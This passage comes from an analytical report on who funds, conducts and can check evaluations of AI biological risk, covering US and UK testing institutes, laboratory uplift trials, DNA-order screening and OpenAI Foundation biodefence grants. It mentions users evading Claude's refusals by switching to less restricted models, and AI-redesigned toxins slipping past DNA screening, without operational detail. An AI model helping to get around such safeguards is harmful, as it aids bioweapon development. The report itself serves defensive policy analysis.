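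The government has also kept its testing rules from the public. The White House completed a voluntary testing framework in August but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued for documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government that month. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the government still declined to produce key documents in November.

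By then CAISI had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and no permanent director. It was still not publishing its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked CAISI's staff to report informally to one of its offices. A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House to work under Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios. Critics fear that officials could alter or mute findings to suit the industry. Others argue that working closer to the president could bring the testers more attention and money.

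The administration is relying on the companies to police themselves. Under a voluntary accord signed in September, they promised to set up internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026. An independent committee that will assess compliance is due to meet by 31 January 2027, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). In the Associated Press report, Logan Koepke of the non-profit Upturn asked what role this arrangement leaves for government testing.

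UK AISI still publishes test results. On 1 December it described how two OpenAI models had solved its hardest simulated cyberattack, and admitted that they had done so the first time it used the test, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*. UK AISI might have to leave out more when it reports on biology than on cybersecurity.

Information hazards and classified intelligence about an enemy's weapons programme justify some secrecy in government tests, but not hiding which companies have signed an agreement. CAISI also discloses less than it would under the Frontier Model Forum's tiers, which would normally make a test's main findings public. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute, told the Associated Press that the administration is treating model safety as a national security matter that calls for executive discretion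 and secrecy.

### The Los Alamos laboratory study

The collaboration between OpenAI and Los Alamos National Laboratory, which began in July 2024, is the clearest case of a government body contributing something that a company lacks. Earlier studies of AI and biological risk had mostly tested what people could write, with text as both input and output, according to the laboratory's announcement.

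OpenAI and Los Alamos National Laboratory planned to measure how much GPT-4o could help specialists and novices with laboratory tasks, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Partners with Los Alamos National Laboratory for Bioscience Safety Research*. A new group at Los Alamos for assessing AI risks was to lead the work.

For *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, published in December 2025, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues recruited ten Los Alamos employees with no laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to two groups of five. One group could use the internet and ChatGPT o1, a text-based reasoning model. The other could use only the internet.

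The task took three days. Participants put a ring of DNA into *E. coli* bacteria so that they would make proinsulin, which the body turns into insulin. On the second day they grew the altered bacteria and switched on production, and on the third they collected them for analysis. Anyone who failed could try again. The researchers then used mass spectrometry, which identifies molecules by their mass, to check for proinsulin.

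| Result | ChatGPT and internet (5 people) | Internet only (5 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three days at the first attempt | 3 | 1 |
| Completed the task within two attempts | 4 | 3 |
| Analysis confirmed proinsulin | 3 | 2 |

The ChatGPT group did better on every measure, but the numbers are too small to support a conclusion. If the model made no difference, chance alone would put at least three of the four first-attempt successes in the ChatGPT group about a quarter of the time. For confirmed proinsulin, which had five successes in all, the ChatGPT group would come out ahead half the time. Romero-Severson and colleagues acknowledge that their study was too small for statistical significance and write only that the results are consistent with uplift.

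The task was also too easy for the study to show much. An uplift study works best when almost nobody can finish without the model, but three of the five people without it finished. Specialists gave hints to participants who got stuck, which probably raised success in both groups and makes it hard to say what a novice could do alone.

The researchers learned more by watching people work. In early trials, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT with video and voice, but found it distracting and mostly used text instead. It also repeatedly gave instructions to press a red button on equipment that had none. The o1 model seemed to solve that problem, though its long answers slowed people down. Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest that a model could refuse to give specific instructions for operating common laboratory equipment, which might hinder a novice attacker.

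The published study therefore covers only part of the plan. It has no group of specialists, and it reports the video and voice trials as observations, without scores. It doesn't show how much a model that can see the bench helps a beginner, although testing this was the main novelty of the 2024 proposal. The results also came late. OpenAI had begun treating ChatGPT agent as High capability in biology five months earlier, and o1 was no longer its most capable model. Romero-Severson and colleagues concede that laboratory studies can't keep up with every release. They recommend running a few large experiments and using the results to build quicker computer-based tests for later models.

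Both partners have described the work without mentioning that the comparison involved only ten people. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025), a summary published before the full paper, claims that the findings show ways AI can raise novices' skills. OpenAI's *Advancing the next era of national science* (2026) describes the work as a study of how scientists can use AI safely in realistic laboratories, but doesn't mention any results.

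The laboratory paid for the study from its own research fund, and OpenAI provided the models and technical help. Romero-Severson and colleagues state this in the paper and declare no other conflicts, but their declaration covers only the researchers. The laboratory also runs OpenAI's models on its Venado supercomputer for scientists at several nuclear weapons laboratories, which is a possible institutional conflict. Nothing in the paper suggests that this softened the findings. The researchers complained about the product and claimed less for their results than the laboratory's own summary had.

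### What companies tell governments about misuse

Governments also depend on companies to learn how people misuse models already on sale. Only the developer can see users' conversations with the model, so its reports may give the authorities an early warning that they couldn't get from tests.

In September 2026, Anthropic published a threat report with five biological cases from late 2025 to mid-2026. *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026) describes scientists and state-backed research groups seeking help with dual-use work in these cases. In one case, Anthropic's automated filters flagged a request linked to a military research institute. Claude refused, and the user tried to get around this by using less restricted models. Anthropic banned some accounts and limited other suspicious ones to older, weaker models.

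Leong's headline overstates what the cases show. Anthropic stressed that intent is hard to judge in dual-use research. Its head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, said that people rarely ask outright for a bioweapon and more often seek specialised help with one step at a time. The cases are evidence that people with relevant training sought help with risky research, and that some kept trying after a refusal, but they don't establish that anyone was building a weapon.

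Anthropic withheld the names of the scientists and institutions because exposure could damage legitimate research. This is a serious reason, since a public accusation based on a filter and a company's reading of a conversation could ruin an innocent scientist. But withholding the names also prevents the people concerned from publicly correcting the account, and other biologists from judging whether the work was unusual in its field.

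Anthropic shared its findings with government authorities, other AI safety organisations and industry partners. The government authorities are best placed to check the account, because they can compare it with intelligence about the institutions or question the people involved. But the findings may not have included full conversation records. Even with the records of all five cases, an authority would see only cases Anthropic had selected, and could not tell from them how many cases the filters had missed or how often they had flagged harmless work.

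A company has reasons to distort such a report in either direction. Reporting that it caught suspicious users makes its safeguards look effective, while admitting that a model gave dangerous help would embarrass it. McCaslin and colleagues propose third-party attestation for sensitive test results, and this would suit these cases too. A government institute could provide the attestation if the institute had the right to see a random sample of flagged conversations as well as those the company picked, and if its government allowed it to publish its conclusion.

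### The state as evaluator, customer and promoter

The US government tests and buys these companies' models, and wants the companies to succeed. MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google Microsoft and xAI* noted that the May agreements came as the Pentagon was also making deals with large technology firms. CAISI is also the industry's main point of contact in government, and its agreements are meant partly to help officials follow international competition in AI. In August 2026, NIST joined the Genesis Mission, a federal programme to speed up science with AI, and presented this as a way to accelerate AI innovation (NIST, 2026).

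A government that plans to use a model in its own laboratories has a strong interest in knowing whether it is safe. That interest conflicts with the government's other aims when a bad test result would delay a product that other officials have bought or praised. David Sacks, then a White House AI adviser, warned in the Hindustan Times report that an overzealous testing process could slow deployment and hinder innovation. Britain has a similar problem on a smaller scale, since it tests OpenAI's and Anthropic's models while relying on their credits for its AI Biosecurity Lab.

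Some members of Congress have considered moving CAISI out of the Commerce Department, whose main mission is economic growth. One candidate is the Energy Department, which has national security expertise and runs the national laboratories. But it also has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies and uses their models, so the move would bring CAISI closer to a major customer of those companies.

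Political disputes can also affect the government bodies that test AI models. In March 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons, and the two sides went to court. In April the White House forced out CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Burns had worked at Anthropic and had given up his shares in the company to take the job, which is the normal remedy for a financial conflict of interest. Officials were still worried about his ties to Anthropic during the dispute, according to a Washington Post report cited by Tom's Hardware.

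There is no public evidence that the dispute changed a test result, and Anthropic renewed its agreement with CAISI during it. The danger is that the dispute distorts incentives. A tester who saw a director lose his job over his former employer may hesitate to clear that company's model, and the company may share less with a government it is suing. In biology, this could deprive the authorities of early warnings that only developers can give.

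### How far public money and legal duties protect testers

Defenders of government testing reply that a public body, unlike a non-profit, has a budget that no developer can cut off, answers to legislators and courts, and is subject to freedom of information laws. This argument has some force. Congress asked in August why CAISI had stopped publishing, and the Protect Democracy Project could sue for documents. Nobody could use the Freedom of Information Act to get SecureBio's contract with OpenAI. At Los Alamos, a review board had to approve the study before anyone took part.

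The record in 2026 suggests that these protections are weaker in practice. CAISI still has no permanent basis in law, so no statute requires it to test models or publish what it finds. A bill before Congress would provide that basis and allow CAISI up to $20 million a year. The freedom-of-information case had not produced the key documents by November. SecureBio, which takes fees from some developers, released an unflattering result for GPT-5.6 Sol while CAISI was publishing no assessments.

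OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. This may be public-spirited, but OpenAI also has a commercial reason to want its models tested by a civilian body that cannot block releases, rather than by security agencies that might delay them. More money from Congress would still make CAISI better at its job, and its budget is too small for dealing with companies of this size.

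UK AISI has no more power over releases than CAISI has, so legal authority can't explain why UK AISI publishes and CAISI doesn't. UK AISI has more money and staff, but the immediate reason CAISI didn't publish was that the White House instructed it not to. A British government could presumably give UK AISI a similar instruction. A legal duty to publish at least a summary of each biological assessment, with hazardous details removed, would make such an instruction harder to give.

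## Research paid for by industry: a laboratory trial and DNA-order screening

AI companies also pay for research into questions that concern the whole industry, such as how much AI helps novices in a laboratory. Several companies can pool their money for this, which makes it harder for any one of them to steer a project, but every developer would still benefit from a finding that AI gives little help with dangerous biology.

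### How the AI Safety Fund awards its money

The Frontier Model Forum launched the AI Safety Fund in October 2023 with more than $10 million. Meridian Institute's *Meridian Partner, Frontier Model Forum, Launches New AI Safety Fund* (2023) lists the first donors as Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and four charitable donors: Eric Schmidt, Jaan Tallinn, the Packard Foundation and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation. The fund's page, Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, gives the total but not the companies' share.

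The Meridian Institute, a non-profit, ran the fund at first. In *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*, the Forum described it as an independent administrator, although it could call on the technical expertise of the Forum's member companies. The fund chooses a subject and invites proposals, and reviewers pick the winners. Calls in biosecurity and other fields went out in late 2024 and drew more than 100 proposals, and about one in ten succeeded. The California Institute of Technology won money to detect proteins that imitate known biological threats, and the company Faculty AI won money to automate the search for biological risks in AI models. SecureBio is developing tests of whether AI agents can carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm.

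In June 2025, between the call for proposals and the announcement of the grants, Meridian said it was closing down. The Forum has managed the fund directly since then. It announced the 11 grantees that December and credited a "rigorous review process", but didn't name the reviewers or say whether Meridian or the Forum's staff had made the final choices. The Forum plans to spend the remaining money on narrowly defined projects that address urgent obstacles in AI safety and security.

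The change of manager weakens the fund's independence. Meridian could have backed a project the companies disliked without answering to them afterwards. The Forum is the companies' own industry body, and it now decides which obstacles are urgent. The philanthropic donors might object to self-serving choices, and outsiders can look for a pattern of them in the published list of grantees. None of the 11 project titles concerns how companies decide when to release a model.

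The fund has already influenced how evaluators measure biological risk. According to Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* (2025), it supported the Virology Capabilities Test and a set of about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats by the company Nemesys Insights. SecureBio later used the virology test on GPT-5.5, so OpenAI helped to pay for a test of its own model. There is little sign that this made the test lenient, since GPT-5.5 scored at least as well as every specialist who had taken it, an unwelcome result for a developer on a test of biological risk. SecureBio and Nemesys both received further grants in the December round. Funding a good team again is sensible, but the prospect of another grant gives grantees a reason to stay on good terms with the fund.

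Apollo Research, which refuses other grants from organisations it evaluates, is also among the 11 grantees. Either Apollo doesn't apply its rule to pooled money, or it accepted the grant before the rule took effect. Pooled funds may therefore need their own rule.

### A trial with 153 novices

In June 2025 the Forum announced that it was funding a large laboratory study with Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works to prevent pandemics. The study would compare novices who had AI with novices who had only the internet. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that began two weeks after the announcement, with the same design and both funders, so it is almost certainly the same study. The Packard Foundation, one of the AI Safety Fund's donors, also supported it. Most of the researchers work at Active Site, a research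 organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts.

The 153 participants, most of them undergraduates, had no more than two weeks' hands-on experience with the main techniques. All received four hours of training in using AI. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group had access to the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 once these came out during the trial. The models ran without their usual content filters.

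Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They worked alone on five tasks that together imitated producing a dangerous virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless materials. The first task was measuring small volumes of liquid accurately. The next three, which formed the core sequence, were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The last was measuring RNA. Nobody taught the participants how to use the equipment. They received a goal for each task and had to work out the procedure and choose the right materials, with as many attempts as they liked.

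Hong and colleagues had registered their main measure, completion of the core sequence, before the trial began.

| Result | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 53 of 77 (68.8%) | 42 of 76 (55.3%) |
| Completed the cell-growing task, regular attenders only | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) |

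The AI group did no better than the comparison group on the main measure. It did better at growing cells, and the difference was statistically significant among participants who attended regularly but narrowly missed significance among all participants. It also finished that task about six days sooner on average. Hong and colleagues divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

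The participants' records help explain the mixed results. The models gave workable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often suggested wrong sequences and materials for assembling DNA. People in the AI group asked for materials sooner than the others, but chose the correct ones at a similar rate. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. During the trial, the AI group became less confident that the models were helping, while people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them.

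### Why nine completions settle so little

Only nine people completed the core sequence. If two more people in the AI group had finished, that group would have been ahead, 7.8% to 6.6%. Hong and colleagues calculated that the AI group's completion rate was 0.79 times that of the internet group, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters or raising it to more than two and a half times the internet group's rate.

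The researchers had planned for many more people to finish. Based on pilot work, they had assumed that 18.8% of the internet group (about 14 people) and 40.4% of the AI group (about 31) would do so. Specialists and experienced forecasters surveyed in a companion study expected 12% and 27%. With so few people finishing, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would mean a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. Even if AI had tripled the odds, the trial would have missed the effect about a quarter of the time.

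Hong and colleagues tested only whether the AI group did better, and the P value for this main comparison was 0.759. This means that if AI had no effect, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to the AI group about three quarters of the time. It doesn't mean there is a 76% chance that AI has no effect, though it is easy to misread that way.

The researchers also fitted a statistical model to all five tasks at once. The model allows for differences in skill between people and uses the results on each task to improve the estimates for the others. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This means there is a 95% probability that the true value lies in that range, if the model's assumptions are right. On the same assumptions, there is about an 86% chance that AI helps at all. The interval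 has the same upper limit as the earlier one by coincidence, since this one is for a single typical task and the earlier one is for the whole core sequence.

This estimate is more informative than the nine completions, but it is less reliable than a planned analysis because Hong and colleagues chose it after seeing how few people had finished. It also depends on the assumption that AI's effect on one task helps predict its effect on another. The trial gives some reason to doubt this, since the models were much more useful for growing cells than for assembling DNA.

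Hong and colleagues conclude that mid-2025 models "did not substantially increase" novices' completion of complex procedures but brought a modest benefit. The evidence supports the modest benefit reasonably well, but whether it supports the first claim depends on what "substantially" means. The pooled analysis makes more than a 2.6-fold improvement on a typical task unlikely, but a twofold improvement remains possible. That could matter a great deal if it doubled the number of people able to make a biological weapon, even if it might not matter much in a teaching laboratory.

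In the Los Alamos study, by contrast, the task was too easy. A future trial would be more informative if perhaps a fifth of the internet group could finish, close to the rate Hong and colleagues had planned for. They recommend larger pilot studies or more time for participants to get closer to that rate.

### How far the funders could influence the trial

A finding of little uplift suits the companies behind the Forum, because it weakens the case for delaying models or adding safeguards that annoy customers. Studies in other industries have found that sponsored research tends to favour its sponsor, so suspicion is reasonable. But that suspicion has to be checked against the trial's design, which had several features that made the result hard to bias.

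The staff who scored the samples did not know which group they came from. Two couriers, who had no part in the scoring or analysis, collected the samples and mixed them across the groups. The researchers registered their analysis plan and wrote their code before learning who had been in which group. On the second day of the trial, they added an easier standard for measuring liquids because few people were passing. They also reduced the amount of assembled DNA required before anyone had submitted any. They later switched to a statistical test better suited to small numbers, and after the trial they lowered the pass mark for virus production because participants had received too little DNA to reach the original one. The researchers disclosed these changes and made them before knowing which group would gain, which makes the changes less suspicious.

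Other choices made the trial more likely to find uplift. The researchers trained participants to use AI, removed the filters and offered the best models from three companies. A sponsor that wanted AI to look useless would probably have preferred a single older model with its filters on. Sentinel Bio's interest also differs from the companies', since a non-profit that works on pandemics might attract more support if the danger looked greater.

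The funders had some influence on the design and publication. Hong and colleagues state that the funders advised on parts of the design but had no authority over it. They also thank staff from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon for help with design and operations. Blinding can't correct for a bad choice of task, and company staff could have favoured a harder task without anyone noticing. There is no evidence that they did, and the independent forecasters also greatly overestimated how many people would finish.

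The arrangement for publication is harder to defend. An advisory board of ten specialists judged the risks of publishing and authorised the paper. The Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on this board, which the Forum had called independent when it announced the study. The risk review was legitimate, because a trial like this could produce results that are dangerous to publish. But if the AI group had done very well, a member representing the companies would also have had a commercial reason to favour withholding the results. The trial was registered and publicly announced, so people would at least have noticed if no results had appeared.

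The researchers declared no competing interests. None of them lists an AI company as an employer, so this may be correct for each of them. But the declaration doesn't cover the possible conflict of an organisation that runs costly trials and may want the same funders to pay for the next one. The paper names the funders and their seats on the board elsewhere, which is better disclosure than in SecureBio's report on GPT-5.5.

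The funding is therefore a reason to check the trial carefully, and the available checks show no sign of distortion. But the result does not prove safety. The numbers are small, and the models date from mid-2025, several generations ago. Participants could not study between sessions. They also did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project, all of which an attacker would have to do. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate. The trial also provides little evidence about people who already have training, such as the scientists in Anthropic's threat report.

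### Microsoft's test of DNA screening

A second line of research has examined attempts to turn computer designs into physical material. Researchers usually order custom DNA from specialised suppliers, which are an important checkpoint because their software compares each order with known dangerous sequences. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* (2025) recounts how Eric Horvitz, the company's chief scientific officer, began to wonder in late 2023 whether AI could redesign known toxins so that the software would no longer recognise them.

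Horvitz and his Microsoft colleague Bruce Wittmann used AI tools to design altered versions of a dangerous protein. They then asked two large DNA suppliers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, to check how well existing screening would detect them. The screening missed them. This exposed a weakness in the screening, but the altered proteins would not necessarily be usable as weapons, because a protein that looks right on a computer may not work in reality.

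The two then brought in screening-software developers, biosecurity specialists and others to find a fix. They borrowed their approach from cybersecurity, where people who find a flaw usually keep it secret until a fix is available. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* (2025), the partners worked in confidence for ten months and delayed publication until suppliers had widely adopted the improved software. They released a first account, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, in December 2024. The main paper, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025), appeared in *Science* in October 2025. The journal's editors wrote that the updates greatly improved the software's ability to identify sequences that suppliers should restrict.

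*The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study, tested four of the repaired tools against another way of disguising an order. Two performed well without any changes. Of the other two, one missed too many dangerous sequences and the other raised too many false alarms, but newer versions of both did better. The researchers scored the tools from −1 to 1, where 1 means that a tool sorts every sequence correctly. In one of the harder conditions, the scores still ranged from about 0.5 to 0.8, so a supplier's choice of software affects how well its orders are screened.

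For the dangerous examples in the follow-up, the researchers used only designs that at least three of the four tools had caught in the earlier study. The results therefore show whether the tools still recognise those designs under harder conditions, but not how they would handle designs that most of them had missed before, which would worry a supplier most.

Even if every supplier installs the repair, the software will still work mainly by looking for similarity to known threats, so it would miss a harmful protein that looked very different from all of them. Wittmann and colleagues think current AI tools are largely unable to make such proteins. *Experimental evaluation of AI-driven protein design risks using safe biological proxies* (Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues, 2025), a laboratory study using harmless proteins, supports this view, although some of the same people worked on both studies.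 The review *Beyond sequence similarity* (2026) proposes software that would predict what a protein does, starting with toxins, instead of checking what it resembles. Wittmann and colleagues say no such system is ready for use.

The project's main benefit is that suppliers fixed a serious weakness before anyone is known to have exploited it. Microsoft had the AI expertise to find the problem, and the DNA companies and software developers had the systems that needed fixing. But many of those who tested the repaired tools also have a stake in them. Employees of Microsoft, two DNA suppliers and several companies that develop screening software helped write the follow-up. The follow-up identifies the tools only by number, which prevents attackers from seeking out a supplier with weak screening but also prevents customers and regulators from asking that supplier to improve.

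### Who can see the restricted data

The researchers needed to publish enough detail for other scientists to check the work, but publishing everything would have helped attackers. *Science* rejected their cautious first version because the description was too vague for anyone to reproduce the study, according to The Tech (2025), the student newspaper of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Horvitz told the newspaper that the vagueness was meant to keep bad actors from replicating the work.

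The solution was managed access, which means that applicants must show who they are and why they need the material. Microsoft arranged this with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit in Geneva. Access works in four steps:

1. The researchers sort data and software into levels, from low-risk summaries to the most sensitive programs.
2. An applicant gives IBBIS a name, an employer or university, and the intended use.
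3. A committee of biosecurity experts decides whether the applicant is a legitimate scientist doing relevant work.
4. A successful applicant signs an agreement, which includes a duty of confidentiality, and receives the material.

IBBIS can release material more widely once the danger has passed, and another trusted organisation is to take over if IBBIS closes. IBBIS also controls access to the sensitive data from the 2026 follow-up.

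Microsoft confirms that it pays for the service through an endowment to IBBIS, a sum meant to support the programme permanently, but its account of the arrangement doesn't include the amount. An endowment protects independence better than a yearly grant because the recipient doesn't have to please the donor to get the next payment. IBBIS might still hope for other money from Microsoft, and outsiders can't judge how much the gift matters to its budget without knowing the amount.

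IBBIS also has a more direct interest in the research, because one of its staff, Tessa Alexanian, helped to write both the *Science* paper and the follow-up. A scientist who suspects a mistake in either would have to ask an organisation involved in the work for the data needed to prove it. IBBIS has good credentials for handling dangerous information. Its leader, Piers Millett, previously held a senior post supporting the Biological Weapons Convention, according to Founders Pledge's *International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science*, an assessment for charitable donors. The committee may well treat critics fairly. Publishing the number of requests it receives and refuses, with broad reasons, would let others check whether it does without revealing anything hazardous.

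Other organisations want to extend managed access from data to AI tools themselves. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) sets out such a system for NTI. Jaime Yassif, a biosecurity expert at NTI, says it next plans to define risk levels for the tools and build a demonstration platform. Sentinel Bio paid for the framework, and Sarah Carter also sat on the novice trial's advisory board. The same funders and experts therefore help to decide several of the field's most important questions, though this is hardly improper when there are so few specialists.

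### Who set the questions and who can check the answers

In the novice trial, the funders chose the general subject, and the researchers designed the study with advice from the funders and AI companies. At Microsoft, a senior executive chose the question and his staff led the work, which gave the company more control over the framing. The project treated the problem as a flaw in DNA screening, which placed most of the repair work on suppliers and their software developers. A different group might have started by asking whether developers should restrict the most capable protein-design tools. Wittmann told Microsoft's writers that offering a solution "helps avoid a knee-jerk reaction" that would stop people from using the tools for good. He may be right, but avoiding that reaction would also suit a company that develops AI.

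Funders had less formal power over the publication of Microsoft's paper than over the trial's, at least once Microsoft's paper reached a journal. Microsoft and its partners decided together when to disclose the weakness, after consulting government agencies and biosecurity organisations. The editors of *Science* could then refuse the paper, and did until the researchers offered a way for others to examine the evidence. Hong and colleagues released their paper on the trial as a preprint, which doesn't require approval from a journal's reviewers. The only body known to have had the power to stop it was the board on which two funders sat.

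Both studies are difficult to check. Hong and colleagues published their analysis code, which makes statistical errors easier to find. Repeating their trial, however, would require a suitable laboratory, about 150 paid volunteers, two months and models without their usual filters, which probably only the developers could provide. Microsoft's study needs no laboratory, so an IBBIS-approved researcher could examine the designs at much lower cost, but rerunning the screening would still require help from the companies that make the software. Independent researchers therefore can't repeat either study without the cooperation of companies that have a stake in the result.

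## Grants and investments in biological defence

AI companies also fund defences meant to work whichever AI model an attacker has used, such as systems that detect outbreaks early. The main examples come from OpenAI. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit tied to the company, gives large grants, while the company gives smaller ones and invests in young biodefence firms, directly and through its start-up fund.

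### How the OpenAI Foundation is tied to the company

OpenAI became a for-profit company in October 2025 but left the Foundation in control, according to *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The Foundation owns about 26% of the company and has rights to further shares. Its tax filing valued the shares it owns at about $140.2 billion and the rights at about $26.8 billion at the end of 2025, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). On these figures, the Foundation has more assets than any other charity in the United States, including Harvard University.

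The two figures add up to the full $167 billion, so practically all of the Foundation's wealth is in OpenAI. A strict new law or a scandal about OpenAI's models could reduce the value of that stake and leave the Foundation with less to give away. The Foundation therefore shares the company's financial interests, even if nobody at the company tells it what to do.

The two organisations also have almost identical boards, according to Jeff Kaufman, who negotiated SecureBio's grant. One exception is Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who has worked at CAISI. The OpenAI Foundation appointed him to its board in September 2026, but he became only a non-voting observer on the company's board. He also joined the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety practices across OpenAI, including the company. The Foundation is therefore responsible for supervising the company's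 safeguards while it pays for defences in case those safeguards fail.

Some of the Foundation's staff came from OpenAI. Wojciech Zaremba, one of OpenAI's founders, moved to the Foundation and wrote its plan for what it calls AI resilience. Yo Shavit, who had worked on national security policy at OpenAI, also moved to the Foundation. The SecureBio grant began with a conversation in May 2025, when Kaufman first met Shavit, who was still an OpenAI employee. Shavit introduced him to Zaremba, and the Foundation later awarded the grant. Kaufman has the impression that the Foundation makes its own decisions, but he still advises people to pay attention to the incentives.

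### What the Foundation has promised and awarded

The Foundation's announcements combine money it has paid, money it has approved and money it hopes to spend, and only some of it is for biology.

| Amount | Purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|
| About $41 million | More than 200 organisations, nearly all of them American community groups | Awarded in 2025 |
| More than $130 million | Biology, cybersecurity, model safety and young people | Described as being finalised in 2026 |
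| $17.2 million | SecureBio's Detection division | Awarded in August 2026 |
| $1 billion | All of the Foundation's programmes | Approved in the eight months to December 2026, with several hundred million dollars paid out |
| $25 billion | AI resilience, life sciences and curing diseases | Expected "in the years ahead" |

The OpenAI Foundation's first large awards had little to do with biosecurity. Its *Update on the People-First AI Fund* lists $40.5 million for 208 community organisations in December 2025, almost everything the Foundation gave that year. The same announcement committed the Foundation to investing at least $1 billion over the following year. The approvals reported by 凤凰网 suggest that it has kept pace with that commitment, although most of the money may not have reached recipients yet.

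The $130 million is harder to trace. Zaremba wrote that the Foundation would share the grants publicly soon. On 1 October 2026, the OpenAI Foundation's home page still presented his plan as the latest news from the resilience programme, and SecureBio had announced its own grant. The Foundation has been more open about its medical research. In September, Mahajan and Trefethen (2026) announced more than $125 million in grants for scientific datasets in *Public Data for Health* and described some of the projects by name. The resilience grants may have taken longer to complete. But until the Foundation publishes a list, outsiders cannot tell how much of the money goes to biology or whether it favours particular kinds of defence.

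The $25 billion is a statement of intent with no deadline, and SecureBio's grant equals less than 0.1% of it. The Foundation could afford the full sum at the current value of its shares, but it would have to turn a large part of its stake into cash, and the stake could lose value.

### How SecureBio's early-warning system works

In most disease surveillance, laboratories test for each virus or bacterium on a list of known threats. This works well for influenza, but an attacker could engineer a pathogen that matches nothing on the list. If the pathogen also spread for a long time before causing recognisable symptoms, many people might catch it before anyone noticed.

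SecureBio's Detection division uses metagenomic sequencing, which reads the DNA and RNA in a sample without anyone having to decide beforehand what to look for. Staff and partners collect wastewater or nasal swabs and prepare the genetic material for a machine that reads billions of short fragments. Software then searches the results for known pathogens and for signs of engineering, such as part of a virus joined to genetic material that doesn't belong there. An AI system helps analyse suspicious cases.

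Most of the genetic material in wastewater comes from harmless sources, so finding a rare virus takes an enormous number of readings. SecureBio wants to average 80 billion read pairs a week. A read pair is the readings from the two ends of one fragment of genetic material. The laboratory can already process more than 80 samples a week, but it has been processing far fewer because the disposable parts and chemicals are expensive. More funding would therefore allow much of the planned increase without new technology.

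The main target is to cut the time between collecting a sample and having a usable result from fourteen days to three. SecureBio expects most of the improvement to come from faster transport, automated sample preparation and better use of computing power. The benefit could be large for a fast-spreading disease. If infections doubled every four days, a result that arrived eleven days sooner would come when there were about a seventh as many infections. This assumes that the first sample contained enough of the pathogen for the system to detect, which might not happen until many people were infected.

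SecureBio also plans to extend its nasal swab programme to three more cities and to check that its methods don't systematically miss any class of virus. Its own staff and outside consultants will look for ways an attacker could evade the system. The plan covers one year, so the three-day target is due around August 2027. SecureBio's ability to meet it will remain unproven until it publishes results from complete runs, from collection to alert.

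SecureBio describes the project as a demonstration, and estimates that a system able to protect a whole country would need significantly more money and effort. And an alert prevents illness only if a government responds with measures such as protective equipment, isolation or vaccines.

### How SecureBio separates the grant from its model tests

The grant creates an institutional conflict of interest because SecureBio's other division, AI, evaluates OpenAI's models. SecureBio keeps the money in a separate account and charges only Detection's expenses to it. The Foundation made this restriction a condition of the grant, and SecureBio wanted it too. The terms don't limit what anyone at SecureBio can research or publish.

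The two divisions have separate leadership, budgets and deliverables. No one in Detection, including Kaufman, reviews the evaluation reports before publication. Kaufman has also told the head of the AI division that he agrees that division should ignore any effect on Detection's chances of further funding. Shavit wanted to check before the award that SecureBio's policies were robust enough.

This firewall separates money and decisions but not information. SecureBio's staff knew about the negotiations, and Kaufman discussed with the AI division whether to accept the grant. He reports that its members repeatedly encouraged him to take it because they didn't expect it to affect their work. Consulting them was reasonable, since they had the most to lose if outsiders stopped trusting SecureBio. But as a result, the people who judge OpenAI's models know what their colleagues could gain or lose.

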